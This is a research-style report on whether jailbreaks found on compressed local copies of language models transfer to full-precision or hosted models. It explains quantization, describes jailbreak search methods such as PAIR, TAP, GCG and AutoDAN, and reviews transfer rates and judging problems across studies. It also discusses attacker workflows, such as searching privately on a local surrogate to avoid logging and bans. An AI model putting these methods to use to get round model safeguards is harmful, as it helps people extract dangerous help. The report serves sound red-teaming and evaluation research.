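# Whether jailbreaks found on compressed local models transfer to full-precision hosted models

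## What a compressed local copy is, and what it means for a jailbreak to transfer

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight, so that anyone can download and run them. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, runs on a provider's machines, and users reach it over the internet. Developers mostly release open weights in 16-bit formats, which this report calls full precision. Many users make a compressed copy by storing the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on a desktop computer.

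Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. It transfers if someone finds it on one model, the source, and it also works on another, the target. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe the danger that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open-weight stand-in, or surrogate, and then immediately use it on a closed system. A hosted service can charge for every attempt, log it and close the account behind it, but on a private computer the attacker can fail thousands of times without being charged, observed or banned. How much this helps the attacker depends on how often the successful jailbreaks transfer. That rate also matters to people who test models for weaknesses before release, since they too would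 rather search on cheap hardware.

### How quantization works

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values. The computer stores each weight as a small whole number and multiplies that number by a scale, shared by a group of weights, whenever it needs the weight again. For N bits, *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) sets the scale to Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1), where max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group, and the restored weight is Δ × round(w/Δ). Four bits allow sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7. If the largest absolute value in a group is 0.80, the scale is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

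| Original weight | Stored whole number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The smallest weight has been rounded to zero. With 8 bits the scale would be 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625, and no error in this group would exceed about 0.003. The largest weight sets the scale, so one outlier reduces accuracy across the group, and practical formats therefore keep groups small. Q4_0, one of the 4-bit formats compared in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), uses one scale for every 32 weights.

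The saving in memory is easy to estimate. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16, 8 and 4 gigabytes, plus some working memory for the conversation. Real files come out slightly larger because they also hold the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, into thirteen formats and ran each copy through five standard benchmarks. Four rows give the picture, with the file sizes converted to gigabytes:

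| Format | Size | Average of five benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The copy is about as capable as the original down to 4 bits. But none of the five benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the scores don't show how rounding affects safety training.

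The literature on compressed models often mentions two rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and a file format, GGUF. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in each layer column by column. After rounding a column, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output on a small set of sample texts as close as possible to the original. The method compressed models of about 175 billion parameters in roughly four hours on a single graphics processor. AWQ is based on the observation that 1% or less of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that the way to find them is by the size of the layer's inputs rather than the size of the weights. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which reduces the relative error where it would do most harm. Lin and colleagues used AWQ to run a 13-billion-parameter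 model on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, and can store weights in formats such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M.

### How people and programs search for jailbreaks

The oldest jailbreaks are prompts that people write by hand, often putting the request inside a role-play or a fictional story. Writers keep and share what seems to work, without using a program to score the prompts. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *One Leak Away* that writing one requires no access to the target model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten popular templates from a public website. On average, these worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna-13B, a 2023 open-weight chat model, 3% of requests to GPT-4, and none to Meta's Llama 2.

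Chao and colleagues then automated the writing of jailbreak prompts with a method called PAIR. One language model (the attacker) drafts a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and drafts another prompt. The search optimizes only for the judge's verdict, and it only needs to send prompts to the target and read the replies, as any user can. The experiments allowed at most 90 queries per request, and successful jailbreaks of Vicuna took ten queries on average.

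*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which needs the same access but explores more widely. In each round, the attacker model writes several variants, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the replies, and the best prompts go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and about 38 queries for the best earlier method.

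Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is a different kind of search. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string that usually makes no sense to a reader. The search scores each suffix only by how likely the reply is to open by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to agree will carry on. At each step, the program computes gradients, which estimate how changing each token in the suffix would alter that likelihood. It then tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best one. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and Chao and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 256,000 queries per request.

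The value of a local copy therefore depends on the attack method. Someone using PAIR or TAP could attack a hosted model directly, so working locally only saves money and keeps the work private. Someone using GCG needs the model's weights, which the provider of a hosted model doesn't release, so they must find the suffix on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues reported such transfer to several hosted chatbots in 2023.

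### Two ways to count transfer

Suppose a researcher tries 100 prompts, 60 of them work on the source, and 24 work on both source and target. Papers use the word "transfer" both for the 40% of prompts that worked on the source and also work on the target, and for the 24% of all prompts that work on both.

- The conditional transfer rate divides the prompts that work on both models by those that work on the source: 24 / 60 = 40%.
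- The joint success rate divides the same 24 by all the prompts tried: 24 / 100 = 24%.

The joint rate equals the source's success rate multiplied by the conditional rate (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24), so it can never exceed the source's success rate. An attack that rarely works on the source will have a low joint rate even if every success transfers. Tan and colleagues report the joint rate, which they call the "transfer success rate", while Chao and colleagues report the conditional rate.

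Choosing between the conditional and joint rates can change which attack ranks higher. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, 57% of the GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, compared with 52% of the PAIR prompts, which gives GCG a slightly higher conditional rate. But PAIR had jailbroken Vicuna on 88% of the requests and GCG on only 56%. Multiplying each attack's two rates gives a joint rate of about 46% for PAIR and 32% for GCG. An attacker should care about the joint rate before starting to search, and about the conditional rate once they have a working local jailbreak.

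A third figure often appears beside these two, the plain attack success rate on the target, which counts every prompt that works there whether or not it worked on the source. If 10 of the 40 prompts that failed on the source work on the target, this rate is 34%. A prompt that failed locally then had a 25% chance of working on the target, compared with 40% for one that succeeded locally, so the 40% alone makes local testing look much more useful than it is.

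### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

All of these rates depend on a judge, the person, rule or model that labels each reply a success or a failure. The simplest judge is a rule that searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. This rule cannot distinguish useful help from empty compliance, where the reply doesn't refuse but provides nothing useful.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring method matters by running eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but only 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model graded the content of the same replies. The researchers read 50 of the replies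 from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains the gap.

Graders of content follow a rubric, and a common one comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A grading model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

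The rubric gives a score of zero to both refusals and answers with no substance. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, phrase matching overestimated the human score by an average of 0.484 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the rubric overestimated it by 0.012. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which is one reason so many apparent successes are worthless.

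A stricter judge can raise fewer false alarms but still miss many real jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with a panel of three experts on 100 replies, phrase matching wrongly reported a jailbreak in 23% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, did so in only 7%, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. No fixed correction converts one judge's rate into another's, because the gap between them varies by attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, a classifier trained on human preferences gave the translation attack a rate of 62.7%, far above the content grader's. For an attack built on nested fictional stories, the classifier's rate was 0% and the content grader's was 37.3%.

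A lax judge's errors on either model can distort the measured transfer rate. If 20 of the 60 local successes were empty and none of those 20 worked on the target, the rate among real jailbreaks is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and the judge has made transfer look rarer than it is. If the judge counts the same empty replies as successes on both models, it can make transfer look more common instead. Heavy compression may add to the problem, since a damaged copy that produces garbled text will also produce fewer clear refusals.

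### Repeated attempts and plain requests

Most chat programs pick each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety. Nguyen and colleagues tested this effect by sending Llama 2-7B each of the 50 requests a hundred times, with no jailbreak added. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running local models. The model had answered none of the requests on a single attempt. Over a hundred attempts, every request had at least one success as judged by phrase matching, compared with 50% of requests as judged by the content grader and about 42% by an informal reading by hand.

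Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons go wrong because the two success rates estimate different quantities. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Local experiments invite this mistake because local attempts are free, while each attempt on a hosted model costs money and takes attention. An attacker might therefore make ninety attempts locally and only one on the hosted model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on both models, the chance of at least one success would be about 60% locally and 1% on the hosted model, although the two are equally vulnerable.

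Selection also affects the transfer rate. Some prompts that worked once on the local model succeeded by chance and would fail on a second try on the same model. A 40% transfer rate should therefore be compared with the rate at which those prompts work again on the local model, which may be well below 100%. Angell and colleagues guard against chance successes by drawing ten replies to every prompt and recording the average score, which they call the strength of the jailbreak, separately from the best score.

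Finally, a study of transfer needs to measure how the target model responds to the same requests without a jailbreak. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) tested 56 plain requests, ranging from mild to severe, on Vicuna-13B and two 4-bit copies of it. By human judgment, the original complied with 33.9%, the AWQ copy with 44.6% and the GPTQ copy with 39.3%. The AWQ copy answered only six more requests than the original and the GPTQ copy three more, too few to say much about compression. But a jailbreak adds nothing if the target would have answered the plain request, which could be the case for a third or more of the requests on these models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain requests the same number of attempts as the attack, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the jailbreak's wording.

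### What lies between a local copy and a hosted system

Five differences can stop a jailbreak that works at home from working elsewhere.

- Precision. The copy holds rounded weights. Even two 16-bit formats disagree: Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in the BF16 and FP16 formats, with random choice switched off, and 49–100% of prompts produced different text. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference decides between them, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Different text need not mean a different decision to refuse, though. Nor do hosted models always run at full precision themselves.
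- Size. A desktop computer may hold a model of 4 or 8 billion parameters, while the hosted member of the same family has hundreds of billions.
- Fine-tuning. A company may take an open-weight model, train it further on private data and offer only the result. The attacker then has the parent but not the child, which is the situation Tan and colleagues study.
- Developer. A model from another company has different training data and different safety training, and often a different design. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model worked far more often on larger Qwen models than on hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those attacks hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, which is a related problem to jailbreaking but not the same one.
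- Filters. A provider can place separate classifiers around the model to block a prompt or replace a reply. Llama Guard can serve as one. Mehrotra and colleagues still broke through it in most cases, but their search ran against the protected system and could learn from its responses. A search on a bare local copy never meets the filter.

If someone finds a jailbreak suffix on a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model and then tries it on Claude, the two systems differ in precision, size, developer and filters. Any of these differences could explain a failure. Measuring the effect of one requires holding the others constant. Precision is the easiest to isolate, because anyone can quantize an open-weight model and test the copy alongside the original.

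## Vicuna 13B and its 4-bit copies: a direct test of transfer between precisions

In 2024, Belkhiter and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B v1.5 at full precision, then sent the same prompts to two 4-bit copies, one made with AWQ and one with GPTQ. Prompts that a program had optimized on the original worked much less often on the copies. Vicuna is an old model and was never hard to jailbreak, but few experiments change only a language model's precision.

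### The experiment

The HarmLevelBench dataset contains 56 short "How to" requests, covering seven topics at eight levels of harm. Requests about killing, for example, range from stopping a Python script to killing a president. Belkhiter and colleagues rate the lower four levels as legal and ethical, so answering half of the dataset would do little harm. One topic, built on the word "shot", consists mostly of innocent questions about things such as espresso, flu vaccines and archery.

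They sent the requests in seven ways. Three need no search: the plain request, the request after a misleading preamble, and the request inside a role-play written by another language model. PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. PAIR, the loop of attacker model and judge, had up to 25 tries per request. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and repeatedly creates new ones from them, keeping the prompts that make an agreeing reply most likely. GCG uses gradients to find an adversarial suffix.

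The table gives the percentage of requests that human readers judged successful. In the two middle columns, the copies received the prompts from the attack on the original. For the last column, Belkhiter and colleagues ran each attack from scratch on the AWQ copy, but not on the GPTQ copy.

| Attack | Original | AWQ, prompts from original | GPTQ, prompts from original | AWQ, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
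| Plain request | 33.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 |
| Misleading preamble | 30.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| Role-play | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| PAP | 80.4 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 67.3 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 85.7 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 71.4 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 66.1 |

Only the PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG rows measure the transfer of an optimized prompt. For the other four attacks, the direct and transferred figures on the AWQ copy are identical under every judge, evidently because the prompts were the same. Those four rows compare how three models respond to fixed prompts.

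AutoDAN succeeded on all 56 requests on the original, so its 71.4% and 67.9% success rates on the copies are also its conditional transfer rates. For PAIR and GCG, the published totals give only a range. PAIR succeeded on 53 requests on the original and 37 on the AWQ copy. At most three of those 37 can be requests it failed on the original, so its conditional rate is between 34/53 and 37/53, or 64–70%. The same reasoning gives GCG 38–46% on the AWQ copy and 44–52% on the GPTQ copy.

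### Failed transfer or a harder target

A transferred prompt can fail because the search fitted it too closely to the original model, or because the copy is harder to jailbreak by any route. Direct attacks on the AWQ copy help separate these causes. GCG's success rate fell by 50 points when suffixes found on the original were used on the copy, but a fresh search on the copy reached only 66.1%. About 27 of those points therefore come from the copy being a harder target, and the other 23 from using suffixes found on a different model.

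| Attack | Total drop in points | Drop with a fresh search on the copy | Further drop with prompts from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 28.5 | 8.9 | 19.6 |
| AutoDAN | 28.6 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| GCG | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |

All three attacks lost roughly 20 points when their prompts were moved between the models, although the methods have little in common. GCG did worst overall because it also performed poorly when run directly on the copy, and Belkhiter and colleagues don't explain why.

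They conclude that quantization generally makes a model more robust to transferred attacks. "Robust" overstates the protection, since PAIR jailbroke a quantized copy on 86% of requests and AutoDAN on 93% when they could search on it directly. The transferred prompts did worse mainly because the search had been run on a different version of the model. An attacker who knows the target's compressed format can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model in the same format and searching on that.

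### How far to trust the numbers

With 56 requests, chance can move a success rate by about 13 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) = 0.13, the 95% margin). The gaps between the AWQ and GPTQ copies on the optimized attacks are about five points at most, too small to interpret. The 50-point fall for GCG is far too large to be due to chance. The drops of about 20 points from a fresh attack to a transferred one are less certain, because the margin for a difference between two such rates is roughly 14 to 18 points. These margins also assume that the requests are unrelated, but many within a topic are near-paraphrases of each other.

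GCG's transferred suffixes had little or no advantage over the plain requests. On the AWQ copy, 24 requests succeeded with a suffix and 25 without one. On the GPTQ copy, 27 succeeded with a suffix and 22 without one. Transferred prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN helped somewhat on the AWQ copy, succeeding on 37 and 40 requests, compared with 25 for the plain requests.

Belkhiter and colleagues also report no second run of the successful prompts on the original model. Some of those prompts may have succeeded by chance, which would account for part of the apparent loss from compression.

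The human readers and the GPT judge disagree enough to change the result. Belkhiter and colleagues used a GPT model to sort replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. AutoDAN's success rate on the original was 100% according to the human readers, but the GPT judge found full compliance in only 23.2% of replies. By the GPT judge's count, AutoDAN's rate was the same on the AWQ copy, PAIR's fell from 60.7% to 28.6%, and GCG's rose from 41.1% to 62.5%. The GCG figure looks suspicious, because on every other optimized attack the GPT judge found fewer successes than the human readers did. The human scores are also hard to interpret. Half of the requests are legal and ethical by the dataset's own scale, yet the readers counted only a third of the plain requests as successes on the original.

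The most elaborate attacks worked about equally well at every level of harm on the original model, but the transferred versions worked less often on the 4-bit copies as the requests became more severe. Each level contains only seven requests, so a single reply moves the success rate for that level by 14 points, and the pattern needs testing on a larger sample. If it holds, an average over mild and severe requests overstates transfer for the severe ones, which matter most.

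### The missing test in the other direction

An attacker with a local copy works in the opposite direction, from compressed to full precision. A brief literature search found no study that looked for ordinary jailbreaks on a compressed language model and then tried them on the full-precision original or a hosted version of the same model. Tan and colleagues included quantized models as targets, and other researchers have built prompts to work at one precision and fail at another, but neither tested whether ordinary jailbreaks found on a compressed model transfer to the full-precision one.

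The Vicuna results suggest two opposing effects. A prompt fitted to a 4-bit copy should again work less well on the original. But if the copy is harder to jailbreak, as it seemed to be with GCG, a suffix that works on the copy may work more easily on the original. The data don't show which effect would be larger.

The nearest evidence comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), which tested Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, three small open-weight chat models. Kaya sent the same jailbreak prompts to 16-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics people have used on real chatbots. Kaya used a language model to judge whether each reply at least partly complied with the prompt. Random sampling was turned off, so each version gave one fixed reply to each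 prompt.

Kaya's main interest was whether compression changes the overall rate of compliance. But the paper also gives the number of prompts on which the two versions disagreed, and the transfer rates follow from those counts:

| Model and prompt set | Worked at 4 bits | Of these, also worked at 16 bits | Of those that failed at 4 bits, worked at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 400 test prompts | 139 | 126 (91%) | 54 of 261 (21%) |
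| Llama-3.2-3B, 200 development prompts | 61 | 56 (92%) | 34 of 139 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 development prompts | 107 | 78 (73%) | 19 of 93 (20%) |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 development prompts | 67 | 43 (64%) | 4 of 133 (3%) |

Success on the 4-bit copy predicted success on the original well in every case. On the test prompts for Llama, a prompt that worked locally had a 91% chance of working at 16 bits, against 21% for one that failed locally. The figure for Qwen3-4B may be somewhat low. Its 4-bit version complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on the development prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the larger test set.

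When two models receive the same prompts, the transfer rate is higher from the model that complies less often. The 16-bit Llama complied with 180 of the 400 test prompts and the 4-bit version with 139, and 126 prompts worked on both. The transfer rate is 91% (126/139) from 4 bits to 16 bits and 70% (126/180) from 16 bits to 4 bits. Llama's 70% is close to AutoDAN's rate on the Vicuna copies, although nobody had fitted these prompts to the 16-bit Llama. A loss of that size therefore does not prove that a search has overfitted to its source.

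The gap also varies with the method used to compress a model to 4 bits. Kaya made the 4-bit Llama in the table by plain rounding, the default method of a program for Apple computers, and it complied with the test prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. An AWQ version of the same model complied 1.0 point more often and a Q4_K_M version 2.5 points more often, and chance could explain either difference. The Q4_K_M version's verdict differed from the original's on 11.5% of the prompts, which implies that about 85% of the prompts that succeeded on it also worked at 16 bits.

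To find out what caused the drop, Kaya added artificial errors to the 16-bit weights, matching the size of the real rounding errors. Six versions with shuffled or random errors changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, whereas the real copy had lowered it. The drop therefore depended largely on the specific pattern of rounding errors, and a transfer rate measured on one 4-bit file may not hold for another file of the same model.

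Kaya also reports a retest at the same precision, which the Vicuna experiment lacks, though in a different setting. The model continued a reply whose first eight tokens were already compliant, and it chose its words partly at random. Two runs of the same 16-bit Llama received different verdicts on 18.9% of prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. In this setting, most of the prompts that seemed to fail because of compression could equally have failed because the model was run again.

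These numbers support local testing, but they come from ready-made prompts. A search run on the copy would tend to select prompts that exploit the copy's particular errors, and on Vicuna the equivalent fitting led to a drop of about 20 points. Rates of 64–92% are therefore probably too high for optimized prompts, and more so for GCG suffixes than for prompts written in ordinary language. A proper test would run the searches on the copy, retest the successful prompts there, and then give the original the same prompts alongside the plain requests. Modest hardware could be enough, since Kaya's logged experiments took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

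### What image classifiers show

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) tested transfer between compressed and full image classifiers in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. The attacks change an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The researchers treated transfer from compressed to full models as a threat in its own right. In their example, an attacker buys a company's security camera containing a compressed model, learns how to fool it, and uses the same trick on government products derived from the full model. In their experiments, the altered images transferred in both directions, though attacks based on fast gradient methods transferred slightly less well at low integer precision.

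Zhao and colleagues also tested pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights. Images altered to fool an extremely pruned model did not fool the original. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) also reports limited transfer between pruned and full models, using a single pixel pattern designed to work on many images.

Two later studies tested quantization. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, used small photographs (CIFAR10) and images of house numbers (SVHN). Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, used the larger ImageNet dataset and two versions of ResNet, a common neural network design. The table shows how often the altered images fooled the target model. For CIFAR10 and SVHN, every wrong label counts. The original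 models here use 32 bits.

| Test | From original to compressed | From compressed to original |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 4-bit weights | 73% | 69% |
| SVHN, 4-bit weights | 46% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 at 2 bits | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 at 2 bits | 76.7% | 87.3% |

At 4 bits the direction of transfer made almost no difference, and at 2 bits attacks transferred better from the compressed model than to it. The studies differ more in how much transfer they found, partly because Yang and colleagues allowed pixel changes about twice as large. Bernhard and colleagues call transfer poor and offer two explanations. Rounding can turn a clean value and a slightly altered one into the same stored number, which removes the attack's effect. The gradients of models at different precisions also point in nearly unrelated directions, so an attack that follows one model's gradient is poorly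 suited to the other.

In their results, transfer also depended on which values were rounded. When they reduced both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a network computes from each input) to one bit, images altered against that model had almost no effect on the original, which still classified 88% of them correctly. When they reduced only the weights to one bit, the altered images fooled the original 80% of the time. The weight-only results are the closer precedent for copies in the AWQ, GPTQ and common GGUF formats, which mainly compress the weights. However, weight-only rounding did not protect the image models from direct attacks, whereas the AWQ copy of Vicuna was harder for GCG to break.

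Yang and colleagues found that heavily compressing the source model can even help attacks transfer to a target with a different design. Against ResNet-18 targets at six precisions, attacks built on a 2-bit ResNet-34 succeeded 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for those built on the 32-bit version. But against the 32-bit ResNet-34, attacks built on a 2-bit ResNet-18 did slightly worse than those built on a 32-bit one (80.8% against 83.3%).

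In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) studied models small enough for microcontrollers. They trained uncompressed surrogates on the targets' answers to 50,000 images, then altered new images to fool the surrogates, so the experiment does not test transfer from compressed models to full-precision ones. The strongest attack reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit target from 85.3% to 38.0% and that of its 32-bit counterpart from 84.8% to 40.2%, so the target's precision made little difference to an attack prepared on a separate model.

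These rates may not apply to chatbots. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each precision, and Zhao and colleagues retrained theirs for at least 300 passes through the data after compressing them. Separate training can reduce transfer even at the same precision. When Zhao and colleagues trained two uncompressed networks from different random starting points, 7% of altered images transferred with one design and 60% with another. AWQ, GPTQ and the usual GGUF conversions round the finished weights without retraining, so a compressed chatbot should stay closer to its original, which makes transfer more likely.

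The attacks differ as well. Rounding can erase a small change to a pixel, but the smallest change to a prompt replaces a whole token. Many jailbreaks, such as role-plays, also work through their meaning, and a copy that processes the meaning of text as well as the original should respond in much the same way. On the other hand, a classifier gives one label, while a chatbot writes hundreds of tokens in sequence, and a rounding error that changes an early token can turn compliance into refusal. The models also differ in size. The smallest network that Zhao and colleagues tested has 431,000 parameters, about one thirty-thousandth as many as Vicuna 13B.

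## Prompts that work at one precision and fail at another

Rounding a model's weights can change which requests it refuses, even if nobody has searched for a jailbreak. Some prompts that succeed on a compressed copy will therefore succeed only because of the compression and fail on the original model. Researchers who searched for prompts that work at one precision and fail at another found one for most of the requests they tried, but their method picks out rare cases and doesn't show how common they are.

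### What compression alone does to refusals

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, with copies in three compressed formats. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of requests a safe model should refuse, and a language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. INT8 and INT4 are plain 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The last column gives the share of the smaller model's replies that a simple check flagged as incoherent because more than 30% of their three-word sequences were repeats.

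| Format | Qwen3-4B, requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (original) | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| INT8 | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| INT4 | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42.00% |

The result for Qwen3-4B is weak evidence of a loss. Its INT4 copy fulfilled 57 of 300 requests and the original fulfilled 44, a difference that chance could explain. The AWQ copy fulfilled only 33. The gap between the INT4 copy and the original was larger on DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model agrees to deceive people. The INT4 copy complied with 53.7% of those requests and the original with 42.7%.

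For Qwen3-1.7B, the 21-point rise is far too large to be chance, but much of it may be garbled text. The judge counted 349 of the INT4 copy's 450 replies as successes, and the repetition check flagged 189 as incoherent, so at least 88 of the successes were also flagged. Without those 88, the copy has at most 261 successes, compared with 255 for the original. One reply to a request for an insult just repeated variations of the word "insinuate". A repetitive reply can still contain something harmful, so some of the 88 may be real successes, but the full 21-point rise is not a reliable measure of lost safety.

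When compression raises compliance, it also limits how often local successes can transfer. Of the 57 requests that worked on the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B, at most 44 worked on the original, so the conditional transfer rate is at most 77%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the limit is 73% (255/349). These were plain requests without jailbreaks. If the judge classified the responses correctly, at least about a quarter of the local successes worked only on the compressed copy.

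*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much bigger losses in refusals. It covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in AWQ, GPTQ and seven GGUF formats. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 62 percentage points in the AWQ copy and 68 points in the GPTQ copy. By the same arithmetic, at most 38% and 32% of the plain requests that worked on those copies could also have worked on the original. The losses were 21 to 23 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 12 to 16 points for Mistral-7B. When a judge model labelled the replies, the largest changes in any model were smaller, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

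Users would have had little warning that refusals had fallen sharply on both copies of Llama-3.2-1B, because a standard measure of how closely answers match a reference text rose by about 8 points at the same time. Kadadekar also tried to identify the dangerous copies using four measurements of the models' internals, such as changes in the direction associated with refusing, but these largely failed.

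The effect of compression depends heavily on the format, but a format's name doesn't reliably predict how a particular file will behave. Q4_K_M, the 4-bit GGUF format, changed judged refusal rates by at most 2.7 points in any of Kadadekar's six models. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original, whereas Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused plain requests 23 points less often. The two researchers used different software and prompts. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four compression methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human evaluators, and also found that the best 4-bit method varied.

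Compression also doesn't always weaken refusals. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sent 100 harmful prompts to six models at 16 bits and in NF4, another 4-bit format. They report how many prompts changed verdict and how many of the 16-bit model's refusals were lost. The last column below subtracts the second number from the first.

| Model | Verdict changed | Original refused, copy complied | Original complied, copy refused |
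|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |

In 46 of the 80 changes, the compressed copy refused a prompt that the original answered, so a local tester would have missed those prompts. The counts are rough because Li and colleagues used a keyword rule that treats any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the reply answers the question and only adds a warning.

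*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how much keyword rules for detecting refusals distort the effect of compression in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A rule that makes the same errors at both precisions can shrink a real difference but can't create one. But if compression changes how a model words its refusals, the rule's error changes too, and that change looks like an effect on safety. With a corrected keyword rule, refusals appeared to fall by an average of 4.7 points in the NF4 copies. After calibration against human labels, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points, or 3.0 with a different safety classifier.

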